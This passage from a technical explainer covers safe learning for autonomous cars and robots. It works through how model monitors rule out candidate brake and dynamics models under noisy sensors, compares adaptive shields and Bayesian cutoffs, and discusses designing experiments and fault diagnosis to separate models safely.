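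The main drawback is the number of sets. Three models have seven non-empty subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Van der Vegt and colleagues avoid storing them all at once when they decide whether a winning policy exists, but they show that the policy may need memory that grows exponentially with the number of models. Their method also assumes a finite number of states, whereas a car's position and speed vary continuously. Designers would have to divide these into a grid and prove that no cell treated as safe contains an unsafe state.

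None of this is necessary for unknown brakes, because full braking is already a common fallback and its proof applies to the exact equations. A joint region is more useful when there are few candidates and each requires a different fallback, as with the deer.

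## Deciding when an observation rules a model out

The limits on a µlearning car loosen only when the learner removes a model, so removing the right ones is important. The model monitors determine which models to remove by comparing each observed change of state with the models' equations.

### The condition for a car

The smallest example in Fulton and Platzer is a car that either accelerates at A or coasts, with the plant p′ = v, v′ = a. Suppose it accelerates, and write p₀ and v₀ for its position and speed beforehand and p₁ and v₁ for the values afterwards. The model can explain the change if some duration t ≥ 0 satisfies both of these equations:

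v₁ = v₀ + At and p₁ = p₀ + v₀t + At²/2

A program cannot try every possible t. ModelPlex therefore produces a condition that contains only arithmetic and comparisons. For this car the algebra is short enough to do by hand. The first equation gives t = (v₁ − v₀)/A, and substituting that into the second leaves

v₁ ≥ v₀ and p₁ − p₀ = (v₁² − v₀²)/(2A)

With A = 2 m/s², a car that has sped up from 10 to 12 m/s must have travelled 44/4 = 11 m.

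Most of the models in this report also have a clock, which gives the monitor t directly and lets it rule out more candidates. Suppose the car brakes from 10 m/s and the only sensor shows that it is now moving at 4 m/s. Slowing that much would take 0.75 seconds if B = 8 m/s², one second if B = 6 and 1.5 seconds if B = 4. Without a clock, all three candidates can explain the reading, but if one second has passed, only B = 6 can.

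Designers can also lose the accurate model through careless equations, even without noise. The braking plant described earlier runs only while v ≥ 0. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 4 m/s stops after two thirds of a second, but the plant cannot model the car at rest. When the learner observes the car at the end of the second, all three monitors fail and the set of candidates is empty. Strictly speaking, none of the candidates was accurate. Designers can fix this by adding a case to the plant in which a stopped car stays where it is.

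### What one wrong removal costs

These conditions require exact equality, which real sensor readings will almost never satisfy, so the monitors need some tolerance. Suppose the car measures how much speed it loses in one second of full braking, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. The three candidates predict losses of 4, 6 and 8 m/s. The designers accept any reading within 1 m/s of a candidate's prediction, which divides the range evenly among the three.

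Suppose the true braking strength is 4 m/s² and the sensor reads 5.1. The learner removes B = 4 and keeps B = 6. At 10 m/s, the rule for B = 6 lets the car wait to brake until it is 8.3 m from the obstacle. Because the car can only brake at 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at nearly 6 m/s. The safety theorem no longer applies to this car, and better data will not restore B = 4. A later reading near 4 would rule out B = 6 as well, leaving the set of models empty, and the published listing then permits every action.

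The probability of a reading above 5 is about 2.3 percent in each test. One such reading is enough to rule the model out, and the probability of getting at least one in 30 tests is about 50 percent.

Keeping a false model only restricts the car more than necessary, so a tolerance that is too loose is better than one that is too tight. With brakes, a loose tolerance matters most for the weakest candidate. If the real B is 8 and noise removes that model, the car is still safe as long as the models for B = 4 and B = 6 remain, because it follows their stricter rules, even though the theorem does not apply. When the candidates cannot be ordered this way, as with a deer that may run either way, any wrong removal can be dangerous.

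### Sharing out the chance of error

If the sensor has a guaranteed maximum error, the simplest fix is to use that error as the tolerance. When readings are never off by more than 0.5 m/s, a tolerance of 0.5 m/s never removes the accurate model, however many tests the car makes. Candidates with similar predictions may take longer to separate, but the original theorem still holds.

Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so there is always some probability of wrongly removing a model. The designers can choose the total probability they will accept over the car's whole run and divide it among the tests. This works because the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent.

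Suppose the car makes 100 tests and the total probability of wrongly rejecting the accurate model may be at most 0.001. Dividing this equally allows each test a probability of 0.00001, which requires a tolerance of about 4.4 standard deviations, or 2.2 m/s. The number of candidate models does not affect the tolerance, because removing a false model is never an error.

A tolerance that wide makes each test weaker. If the true B is 4, a single reading removes B = 6 only about a third of the time and B = 5 less than 1 percent of the time. Averaging the readings in groups of 16 helps. Each mean has a standard deviation of 0.125 m/s, and 96 readings provide six means, so each test can use a sixth of the total allowed error probability. The tolerance falls to about 0.47 m/s, and a single mean is then almost certain to remove B = 5.

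If the number of tests is not known in advance, the k-th test can use the total allowed error probability divided by k(k + 1), since these shares never add up to more than the total. With a total of 0.001, the tolerance grows only from about 3.5 standard deviations at the first test to 5.3 at the hundredth.

Designers might be tempted to accept more error in return for faster learning. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Elimination in Active Hypothesis Testing*, measured what that exchange looks like. Their learner chooses sensing actions to find out which of several hypotheses is true. It rules out a hypothesis when the current favourite explains the data much better, which it measures by the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under the favourite. The threshold for removal is

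α·log(1/δ) + b·log t + c

Here δ is the accepted probability of a wrong final answer, t is the number of observations so far, and b and c are constants. Like the growing tolerance, the term b·log t allows for repeated testing. The setting α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the error probability is at most δ. For smaller α, the bound weakens to a constant times δ^α.

The simulations used five hypotheses and five sensing actions with normally distributed readings, with 1,000 trials per setting. With δ = 0.1, lowering α from 1 to 0.2 cut the average time to an answer from 679 steps to 74, but raised the error rate from about zero to 0.486. The theory allows for an error rate this high, since δ^α is already 0.63 when α = 0.2.

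Elimination also saves time at α = 1, because the learner can concentrate its tests on the remaining hypotheses. In the most favourable of three environments, with δ = 0.05, the average fell from 871 steps to 726, a saving of 17 percent (the paper gives 19.9 percent, which is the difference divided by the shorter time). In µlearning, where a wrong removal can cause a crash, the second kind of saving looks much more attractive than the first.

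### Bounds in place of a list

Feng and colleagues built an error budget into the safety guarantee. Their adaptive shield uses the single model with tightening bounds described earlier, rather than a list of candidates. In their train example, where a commanded acceleration u produces a real acceleration of θu + φ, the controller assumes the weakest braking that the bounds allow, which is the lower bound on θ times full braking B, minus the upper bound on φ.

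Suppose B is 6 m/s², θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.5. The train is then guaranteed to brake at 4.3 m/s² or more, so it needs at most 11.6 m to stop from 10 m/s. If readings raise the lower bound on θ to 0.95 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.1, the guaranteed braking rises to 5.6 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 8.9 m. The designers prove in advance that the controller is safe for any bounds that are true, so no proof is needed while the train runs. They must also prove that tighter bounds cannot turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

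The unknown can also be a whole function. In a second train example, the slope of the track adds an unknown acceleration f(x) at each position x, and the designers know only that it stays within fixed limits and changes by at most k per metre. From noisy readings ωᵢ taken at positions xᵢ, the shield computes this upper bound on f(x):

Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + σ·z·√(Σ λᵢ²)

The weights λᵢ add up to 1, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z is the number of standard deviations that the noise exceeds with probability ε. The bound is therefore wrong with probability at most ε.

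With σ = 0.5 m/s² and ε = 0.00001, a single reading needs a noise margin of 2.1 m/s², while 16 equally weighted readings need only 0.53. But some of the 16 come from further back along the track. If k is 0.01, a reading from 20 m away adds 0.2 to its own term. The best balance depends on the track and the sensor, so Feng and colleagues use a learned *inference policy* to set the weights and ε.

Each such inference subtracts its ε from a safety budget, which starts at the failure probability the designers will tolerate. If too little remains, the shield skips the inference. Once the budget is gone, the bounds stop improving, but they still apply, and the train can keep learning to drive within them.

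The arithmetic is valid only under two restrictions. The inference policy can use where and when the train took readings to choose weights, but not the readings' values. Otherwise it could pick the most favourable of ten readings, which would raise a bound's chance of error from 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. The shield also never reuses a reading in a later control cycle. The earlier result may have influenced where the train went next, so reusing the reading would be an indirect form of the same selection.

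The main theorem covers the whole process from sensing to braking. If the initial bounds are true, the starting state satisfies the invariant, and the real system obeys the model's equations and noise distribution, then the entire run is safe with probability at least one minus the initial budget. The noise applies only to observations of the unknown quantities. The controller monitor is still assumed to read position and speed exactly. A real train could not do this, so it would need a further margin.

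Feng and colleagues tested the shield in four simulated case studies. One train repeatedly climbs and descends the same hill, and another runs on a new track in each episode. A robot with a lamp looks for a bridge across a river at night. An aircraft must avoid an intruder that may or may not follow the standard avoidance rules. They compared the adaptive shield with no shield and with a fixed shield whose bounds never tighten. The table gives average returns after training and crashes during training, over three random seeds.

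| Case study | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes with no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
| Train, irregular tracks and low noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
| Train, smoother tracks and high noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
| Robot at the river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft and intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

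Neither shield allowed a crash in training or testing. The unshielded aircraft still crashed 25 times on average in 10,000 steps of testing after its training was over. The absence of crashes is less impressive than it looks, because the simulators obeyed the assumptions of the theorem and the budget was tiny: 0.001 for the whole of training on the hill, and 10⁻⁷ per episode elsewhere. (The aircraft study ran for at least 10,000 episodes, so its total came to at least 0.001 as well.)

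The returns are more informative. The learner behind the fixed shield also received the inferred bounds, but its safety limits did not change, so the difference in returns between the two shields comes from loosening the limits. At the river, loosening them determined whether the robot could do the task at all, because it may not step forward until the shield has a bound on the bridge's location.

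The adaptive shield never added more than 15 percent to the training time, but it requires more work from its designers. Of the 32 proof obligations in the four studies, 27 were proved automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user of KeYmaera X could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

### When nobody can write the equations

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) does not require a hand-written model. Friction, mass and similar properties change from one episode to the next, and the learner cannot observe them. A *function encoder* predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions that a neural network learned beforehand. As the robot moves, the program refits the weights to the transitions observed so far, so it never has to remove candidate models from a list.

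The margin for error comes from conformal prediction, which uses the sizes of past prediction errors to bound the next one. With 99 past errors and an accepted failure rate of 2 percent, the bound is the 98th smallest of them. The basic method is valid if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that keeps adjusting the bound, because the errors of a moving robot are rarely exchangeable.

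The shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and accepts those whose predicted distance from danger exceeds the margin. If none qualifies, it takes the action with the best score, rather than falling back on a braking manoeuvre proven to be safe.

The resulting guarantee is much weaker than that of Feng and colleagues. It limits the average share of steps that violate the safety condition to δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where δ is the failure rate of the predictions and ε̄, which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for steps with no safe action. If ε̄ is close to 1, the bound is also close to 1 and rules out almost nothing. Even with ε̄ = 0 and δ = 0.02, it allows an average of 20 violations in 1,000 steps. The guarantee also assumes that the prediction errors stay calibrated.

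Kwon and colleagues tested the method with two simulated robots on four tasks each. They trained with the hidden properties scaled by factors of 0.3 to 1.7, then tested with more obstacles and with factors of 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5. The complete method, which also trains the policy to avoid risky regions, balanced reward and violations better than six established algorithms, even though those algorithms were given the true hidden values. It did not eliminate violations, and episodes took 5 to 45 percent longer to run than with the underlying algorithm alone. The approach makes sense for a robot that nobody knows how to model and that can tolerate an occasional bump, but a car heading for an obstacle needs a stronger safeguard.

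### Weighting models by probability

A learner can also keep every model and adjust its confidence in each. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability before the observation (the prior) by the probability that model assigned to the observation, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1 across all models. The rescaled values are the updated probabilities (the posterior).

With equal priors, the earlier unlucky reading of 5.1 gives B = 4, the true value, a posterior of 0.31 and B = 6 a posterior of 0.69. If the next reading is 4.0, the posterior for B = 4 rises to more than 0.999. A tolerance of 1 m/s would have removed the accurate model after the first reading, whereas weighting lets its probability recover.

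Using the weights to average the predicted harm over all the models can be dangerous. Suppose B = 4 has a posterior of 0.05 and accelerating would cause a crash only under that model. The average risk is 5 percent, so a 10 percent limit allows the learner to accelerate, even though the car will crash if B is in fact 4.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the worst prediction among the models that remain plausible. The paper proposes this as a runtime check on the actions of AI systems, but the mathematics applies equally to a car. The method relies on a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

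The true model's posterior has at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling to less than a hundredth of its prior, because one divided by that posterior does not rise over time in expectation. Bengio and colleagues compare this reciprocal to a share price on which nobody can expect to make money. If the price had more than a 1 percent chance of ever rising a hundredfold, a buyer could expect to profit by waiting to sell at that point.

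With three equally likely brake models and δ = 0.01, the learner can therefore disregard any model whose posterior is below 1/300 and obey all the others. After the readings of 5.1 and 4.0, B = 6 has a posterior of about 0.0007, so the learner may ignore it. The 99 percent guarantee covers the whole run, so the learner doesn't have to divide the allowed 1 percent chance of error among separate tests. The guarantee also holds when the learner's own choices affect what it observes. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly different cutoff, which compares each model's weight with the combined weight of that model and all more probable ones.

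The cutoff becomes very low when there are many models. In the paper's experiment, a learner chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, without knowing which of 1,024 reward vectors was the true one. An unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the episode. With equal priors and δ = 0.1, the guarantee requires a cutoff below about 0.0001. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, cutoffs close to zero made the check reject almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Intermediate cutoffs did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With high cutoffs, the check usually underestimated the danger of the riskiest actions. The guarantee is sound, but in this test the cutoff it requires made the learner too cautious to be of much use.

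Hard elimination and weighting remove the same models if the sensors are exact and each model predicts a single outcome, because a wrong prediction then has a probability of zero and Bayes' rule removes the model for good. The methods differ when outcomes are uncertain. A model with a disturbance term specifies which outcomes are possible but not how probable they are, which is enough for a monitor. Bayes' rule also requires the probabilities, and if the designers get those wrong, the 99 percent guarantee fails. For the car, hard elimination is better if the sensor has a trustworthy maximum error, and weighting is better if the noise has a well-measured distribution and there are few candidates. Both methods require the accurate model to be on the list from the start.

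### When the system itself changes

Everything so far assumes that the accurate model stays accurate. When the road turns wet or the task changes, the learner has to restore models it had correctly ruled out.

In the intersection-and-crosswalk simulation described earlier, each of Fulton and Platzer's models belongs to one subtask, either avoiding another car at the intersection or avoiding the pedestrian afterwards. The reset between subtasks is safe only if every possible end state of one subtask is a safe initial state for any subtask that can follow it.

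Suppose the intersection ends 15 m before the crosswalk and the brakes may be as weak as 4 m/s². With brakes that weak, the car can stop before the crosswalk only if it leaves the intersection at about 10.9 m/s or less. The intersection's controller therefore has to enforce that limit at the exit, although nothing in the intersection itself requires it. Fulton and Platzer give no crash counts for this test, so it mainly illustrates the condition.

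The same condition applies to a reset in the middle of a drive. Suppose the car has ruled out B = 4 and B = 6 and is 6.25 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, which the rule for B = 8 allows. Rain begins and the learner restores all three models. The rule for B = 4 requires 12.5 m, so the car is already outside that model's invariant and will crash if the brakes now deliver only 4 m/s². If the road had stayed dry, the car could have braked to a stop and restored the models there, but while it was still moving it would have had only half the distance that B = 4 requires.

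A learner that may need to reset must therefore keep enough distance in reserve, which gives up part of what it gained by eliminating models. Designers can limit this loss by choosing where resets happen, such as at every stop or wherever the road ahead is clear. They should not wait for an observation to contradict the surviving model, because by then the car is already relying on more braking power than it has.

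In the track-slope example of Feng and colleagues, the bound on the slope loosens gradually, by k for every metre the train travels from where it took a reading, and the proof takes this into account. The same idea should work for brakes that fade over time, provided the designers know a maximum rate of fading. It does not help with a sudden change, such as a patch of ice.

Weighting doesn't remove the problem either. Bengio and colleagues allow a model to describe a whole sequence of events, including a change partway through, but the list then needs a separate model for each moment at which the brakes might weaken. Each added model leaves less prior probability for the others, which lowers the cutoff and makes the learner more cautious.

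Each reset also begins a new round of tests that could wrongly remove the accurate model. If each round has an error probability of 0.001, the total error probability after 50 resets can reach 5 percent, so the designers have to divide the total allowed error probability among the rounds as well as among the tests within each round.

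## Choosing an experiment that separates the models

If µlearning leaves every choice of action to the base learner and a car mostly coasts, the algorithm could go a long time without ruling out any candidate model of the brakes, because they all make the same prediction about coasting. The active version of the algorithm looks for an action whose result will contradict at least one candidate.

### What counts as an experiment

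Fulton and Platzer define active experimentation as a property of the learner's whole run, based on the steps where more than one model is feasible and some jointly safe action would remove a model. If the feasible set shrinks at every such step, the run has *locally active experimentation*. If it shrinks with a probability ex, given by the elimination rate and strictly between 0 and 1, the run is *ex-active*.

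They also define an action as distinguishing a model m from the accurate model m* if the learner took it while m was feasible and m was no longer feasible at the next step. This definition can only be applied after the action is taken, so it does not help the learner choose one. The learner also cannot choose an action to distinguish m from m*, because it does not know which model is m*.

The learner can choose an experiment by comparing the models' predictions. Fulton and Platzer give each model an extra function that takes the current state, a proposed action and a duration, and returns the state the model expects. The learner can run this function for every feasible model and every jointly safe action. When predictions and sensors are exact, an action rules out at least one model if two models predict different states, because the observed state can match at most one of them. It rules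 out none if all the models predict the same state and the accurate model is among them.

The learner still can't tell in advance which model the experiment will rule out. It can be sure of ruling out a particular false model only if that model's prediction differs from all the others.

Coasting rules out none of the three brake models. After one second of full braking from 10 m/s, however, they predict speeds of 6, 4 and 2 m/s, so a single exact reading identifies the correct one. Braking also delays the car. If B is 6, the car then needs three seconds at 2 m/s² to get back to 10 m/s, and by that time it is 12 m, or 1.2 seconds, behind where coasting would have put it. With exact sensors, a tenth of a second of braking would work just as well, since the models predict 9.6, 9.4 and 9.2 m/s, but the software in this example decides only once a second.

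### Three ways to score an experiment

With more models, several actions may each rule out some of them, so the learner needs a way to rank the actions. Suppose the designers are unsure about the engine as well as the brakes, and also suspect that one of the brakes drags. Six equally likely models remain. The car is moving at 10 m/s with 40 m of clear road, so every action in the table is jointly safe. The entries are the speeds in m/s that the models predict after one second.

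| Model | Coast | Brake | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: B = 4, normal engine | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 2: B = 4, dragging brake | 9.5 | 6 | 11 |
| 3: B = 6, normal engine | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| 4: B = 6, weak engine | 10 | 4 | 11.5 |
| 5: B = 8, normal engine | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 6: B = 8, strong engine | 10 | 2 | 12.5 |

The simplest rule accepts any action that is sure to eliminate at least one model, which is all that Fulton and Platzer's definition of active experimentation requires. A more demanding rule picks the action that leaves the fewest models in the worst case. A third picks the action with the highest expected information. An outcome with probability p provides log₂(1/p) bits, so the expected information is the sum of p·log₂(1/p) over the possible outcomes. Identifying one of six equally likely models takes about 2.58 bits.

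| | Coast | Brake | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure to eliminate a model | yes | yes | yes |
| Models left in the worst case | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Models left on average | 4.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected information (bits) | 0.65 | 1.58 | 1.79 |

Coasting satisfies the first rule, though it probably removes only model 2. The rule still makes progress, because coasting again would remove nothing and the learner would have to try something else. Each experiment removes at least one model, so the learner needs at most five experiments to separate six models. The learner would brake under the worst-case rule and accelerate to maximise expected information.

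If the aim is to identify the model quickly, accelerating first is the right choice. Half the time this identifies the model immediately, and otherwise one second of braking then identifies it. That averages 1.5 experiments, whereas braking first always takes two.

But the learner experiments to loosen its safety limits, and the two models with B = 4 impose the strictest ones. Braking removes both in four cases out of six. Accelerating removes both in only two cases, because a reading of 12 m/s leaves model 1 in the set. Coasting never removes both. So accelerating, which provides the most information, is only half as likely as braking to loosen the limits.

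*Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026) makes the general point that, when a gate admits only actions it can certify, an experiment can tell the models apart perfectly and still certify no further action, however many measurements the learner takes. For the car, this would happen if the learner ran a long series of engine tests when the brakes were the limiting factor. If only one constraint blocks further actions, the best design for loosening it is *c-optimal* design, an old method that estimates a single chosen quantity as precisely as possible.

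Another option is to score each experiment directly by how much freedom it is likely to add. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) considered this in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, for a robot that knows little about where its actions lead. The robot knows only that similar actions from similar states have similar results, with a fixed limit on how much the results can differ. Each transition it has seen therefore narrows down where similar actions from similar states can lead. An action is safe if the robot can be sure of returning to its initial safe region from every possible outcome.

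Their direct score was the expected growth of the region known to be safe, which they report can perform very badly, especially when the motion is continuous. Their alternative divides the expected drop in uncertainty about the outcomes of all actions in all states by the number of steps needed to reach and carry out the experiment. This rewards experiments near the edge of the safe region that do not enlarge it yet but make it possible to enlarge it later.

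The two papers recommend different approaches, but a learner can combine them. For the car, the learner could count only the uncertainty relevant to a safety limit, including limits it will reach after one or two more experiments.

### Binary search and its guarantee

Binary search finds a name in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the name. Generalised binary search extends this to any collection of yes-or-no tests by picking, at each step, the test that divides the remaining probability most evenly. If an even split is always available, ten tests are enough to identify the correct model among 1,024 equally likely ones. When tests have only two outcomes and the models are equally likely, the worst-case rule and the information rule both select the most even split. They selected different tests for the car because accelerating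 has four possible outcomes and braking has three.

Often no test splits the models evenly, and a greedy learner, which always takes the test that looks best now, might then miss a better sequence of tests. But when the tests are noiseless and come from a fixed collection, and the models are equally likely, the average number of tests the greedy learner needs is at most the best possible average times a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

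The wider theory behind such results rests on *adaptive submodularity*, a form of diminishing returns in which the expected gain from a test never increases as other results come in. For example, accelerating removes four of the six models on average at the start, but only one once braking has cut the list to two. If a score has this property and no test is expected to lower it, a greedy learner achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best expected score that any plan could reach with the same fixed number of tests.

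This guarantee still holds if safety constraints permanently rule out certain tests, but only relative to the best plan that uses the remaining tests. It does not bound how much faster a plan with the forbidden tests would have been.

In µlearning, however, the list of safe tests changes, because removing a model can allow a test that the model's rule forbade. The value of that test then rises from zero to a positive number, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

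Suppose there are 101 equally likely models. In one, the road is icy and hard braking is unsafe. In the other 100, hard braking is safe and leads to a different speed in each, so braking hard once would identify the true model once the icy one is ruled out. An ice test shows whether the icy model is true. There are also 50 gentle tests, which divide the 100 models into pairs, and each shows whether the true model is in its pair. The ice test removes about two models on average and a gentle test removes about four, so a greedy learner starts with the gentle tests. Unless the road is icy, it needs about 26 tests on average, while a learner that ran the ice test and then braked hard would need two. With 1,000 models in place of the 100, the greedy average would rise to about 250, and the better plan would still take two tests. The ratio between them grows roughly in proportion to the number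 of models, so no guarantee that grows only with the logarithm of that number can hold for the greedy learner.

Looking two steps ahead would solve this example, because the learner would see what the ice test makes possible. But the computation grows quickly with each further step. Bıyık and colleagues judged it too difficult to optimise over sequences of uncertain actions and settled for the best single experiment. Experiments also move the car, so a greedy choice can use up the road needed for later tests.

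### How long to brake when the sensor is noisy

With a noisy sensor, each model predicts a range of readings instead of a single value, so an experiment is sure to separate two models only if their ranges do not overlap.

Suppose a speed reading can be wrong by up to 1.5 m/s either way, and the car knows its speed exactly at the start of the test. The range of possible readings for each braking strength is then 3 m/s wide. The three braking strengths are 2 m/s² apart, so after t seconds of full braking the centres of neighbouring ranges are 2t m/s apart. The ranges stop overlapping when 2t is greater than 3, so the car must brake for more than 1.5 seconds.

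The car must also start at more than 12 m/s, so that the strongest brakes are still slowing it after 1.5 seconds. From 10 m/s, a car with B = 8 stops after 1.25 seconds, when a car with B = 6 is still moving at 2.5 m/s. The difference only shrinks after that, so the test can't be sure to separate these two models. From 15 m/s, 1.6 seconds of braking would be enough. The ranges would be 7.1 to 10.1 m/s for B = 4, 3.9 to 6.9 for B = 6 and 0.7 to 3.7 for B = 8.

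A shorter test can still rule out a model. After one second from 10 m/s, the models' ranges are 4.5 to 7.5, 2.5 to 5.5 and 0.5 to 3.5 m/s. The first and last do not overlap, so any reading rules out at least one model. The same is true of any test longer than 0.75 seconds. But ruling out a model may not change the limits, as when a reading of 5 m/s rules out only B = 8.

The car must lose the same amount of speed in the experiment even if it brakes more gently. If it applies a fraction u of its full braking for t seconds, neighbouring predictions are 2ut apart, so half braking has to last more than three seconds to separate them. If B is 6, the car loses more than 9 m/s with either full or half braking, and at 2 m/s² it needs at least 4.5 seconds to recover that speed.

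If the starting speed comes from the same noisy sensor, the possible error in the change of speed doubles to 3 m/s. The car then has to brake for more than three seconds, starting above 24 m/s. This is a problem for µlearning as published, because its model monitors compare only neighbouring states. With decisions once a second, the predictions in each comparison differ by 2 m/s, but the error can be as large as 3 m/s, so no single comparison is guaranteed to separate even B = 4 from B = 8. The designers would have to let the monitor compare the latest reading with the one at the start of the experiment.

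When no available action separates the ranges completely, the learner might choose the one whose predictions are farthest apart. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) maximises the average distance between all pairs of hypotheses, because the true one is unknown. This average can be misleading. Suppose three models predict speeds of 4, 4 and 11 m/s under one action, and 4, 7 and 10 m/s under another. The first action has the higher average distance, 4.7 against 4, but it cannot distinguish the first two models, whereas the second separates all three if the error is less than 1.5 m/s. The paper therefore claims only that its method satisfies a necessary condition for reliable identification, not a sufficient one.

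Estimating differences also matters when finding the best of many options from noisy scores. *High-Dimensional Experimental Design and Kernel Bandits* (Camilleri, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2021) describes algorithms that repeatedly discard the options that look worse. These algorithms choose the measurements that best estimate the differences between the remaining options, because an error that raises all the scores equally does not change their ranking.

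### Experiments that are certain to succeed

Control engineers have studied the same problem as *active fault diagnosis*. A machine may be healthy or have one of several faults, each with its own model, and the engineer wants an input that reveals which model applies. An input sequence is *separating* if no possible output fits more than one model. *Set-based state estimation and fault diagnosis of linear discrete-time descriptor systems* (2020) writes this as

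Yᵢ(u) ∩ Yⱼ(u) = ∅ for every pair of different models i and j

where Yᵢ(u) is the set of all outputs that model i allows under the input sequence u. If the output then fits none of the models, the real system is not on the list, so the definition also covers the empty feasible set.

In *Input Design for Guaranteed Fault Diagnosis Using Zonotopes*, Scott, Findeisen and colleagues (2014) showed how to find such inputs efficiently for linear models with bounded disturbances and measurement errors. A zonotope is the shape made by adding line segments together. Two segments make a parallelogram, and three make a hexagon with parallel opposite sides. If each segment represents one source of error, the zonotope contains every combination of errors.

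In a linear model, the input moves the centre of the zonotope of possible outputs without changing its size or shape. Two such zonotopes overlap exactly when the difference between their centres lies inside a third zonotope, built from the segments of both. The inputs that fail to separate two models therefore form a convex set, with the separating inputs around it. For the car, this set contains every braking test in which u times t is at most 1.5.

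Scott and colleagues pick the separating input that does the least harm to the machine's other goals. This is hard because the least harmful input on one side of the block may do more harm than an input on the opposite side. They write the problem as a mixed-integer quadratic program, which can use yes-or-no variables to record the choice of side and can be solved with standard software. The software library *ZETA* (2025) includes a routine of this kind that takes a list of linear models and returns a separating input sequence.

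A separating input isn't necessarily safe. In *Optimal Input Design for Guaranteed Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems*, Massa and Paulson therefore also require the machine to stay within its safety limits under every model on the list, which applies the requirement for a jointly safe action to a whole sequence. Of the inputs that meet both conditions, they look for the one that uses the least energy.

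For nonlinear machines, it is usually impossible to compute the exact set of possible outputs. Massa and Paulson use software that computes a slightly larger set, so any input that passes their check is guaranteed to separate the models. Because each check is slow, they train a neural network to predict which inputs will pass and check the most informative ones. If the network is wrong, it wastes a check, but the guarantee still holds because only an input that passes the check can count as a solution.

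In simulations of a chemical reactor, the method found inputs with an objective value (lower is better) about half that of the best inputs found by simpler sampling methods. The reactor tests had no limits on the state, so they showed that the method can separate the models but not that it can do so safely. Massa and Paulson tested safety on a linear system with five models, where one output had to stay at or below 1. Keeping the fifth model within that limit required a markedly different input from the one that was best without it. Designers therefore have to impose separation and safety together, rather than find the best experiment first and then check whether it is safe.

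The number of comparisons is also a difficulty, since s scenarios give s(s − 1)/2 pairs to separate. If any of five models can apply at each of four steps, there are 625 scenarios and 195,000 pairs. In the brake example, the three models give only three pairs, as long as the brakes do not change during the test.

These methods plan the whole experiment before it starts, so they can find sequences that separate the models even when no single step would, like the longer braking test above. But a fixed plan has to separate every pair of models, including models that the first reading will rule out. Marseglia and Raimondo note that recalculating the plan after each measurement can give better results, but that the calculation is too slow for many machines. µlearning already filters its actions at every step, so it could carry out the first step of a plan, remove models and plan again, if the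 computer is fast enough.

Some experiments can run during normal operation. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (Daniels, Teutsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that minimises both the error in following the planned path and the remaining uncertainty about the machine. The controller makes small informative movements while it works, and returns to ordinary control as its estimates improve. Its constraints hold for every model of the machine that still fits the data. In simulation, this method found faults faster than passive observation did. A car could use the same idea by braking a little earlier and harder than necessary when it has to slow down anyway.

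A looser approach is reasonable when the true model may not be among the candidates. *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control* (2026) designs inputs to tell apart pairs of models of opsins, which are proteins that respond to light. It selects the model that predicts the output better, rather than eliminating a model the first time the data contradict it. In simulation, it chose correctly even when the reference system was noisy and the candidates were not. This suits a laboratory, where choosing the wrong model wastes some time, but it doesn't guarantee safety for a car.

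### When the thing being tested reacts

Unlike brakes, pedestrians and other drivers may notice a test and behave differently because of it. Suppose a car creeps towards a crosswalk to find out whether a pedestrian will step out. The pedestrian sees the car coming and waits, so the learner rules out the model in which the pedestrian crosses and keeps only the one in which the pedestrian always waits. When the car hangs back at the next crosswalk, the same pedestrian steps out. The learner's first observation was correct, but it only showed how the pedestrian behaves when the car is creeping forward.

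According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), any method for predicting an agent's behaviour makes a basic assumption about whether that behaviour is fixed or can change. Early methods assumed it was fixed to simplify the problem, and more of the later ones allow some adaptation. In µlearning, no candidate model with fixed behaviour fits a pedestrian who reacts to the car's recent behaviour, so the accurate model is missing from the set and the safety theorem does not apply.

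The designers can add a candidate model in which the pedestrian waits only if the car has moved forward in the last few seconds. The state then needs an extra variable that records whether the car has done so. Creeping forward can't distinguish this candidate from the model in which the pedestrian always waits, because both predict that the pedestrian will wait. Their predictions differ only if the car holds back, which is also the safer experiment.

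People can also be inconsistent. Albrecht and Stone point out that assuming deterministic choices makes an agent easier to model but rules out mistakes and deliberate randomness. If a pedestrian sometimes crosses and sometimes waits, an accurate model must allow both. Seeing the pedestrian cross or wait once then can't rule out that model or a false one that also allows both. To separate the two, the learner needs repeated observations and must compare how probable each model makes them.

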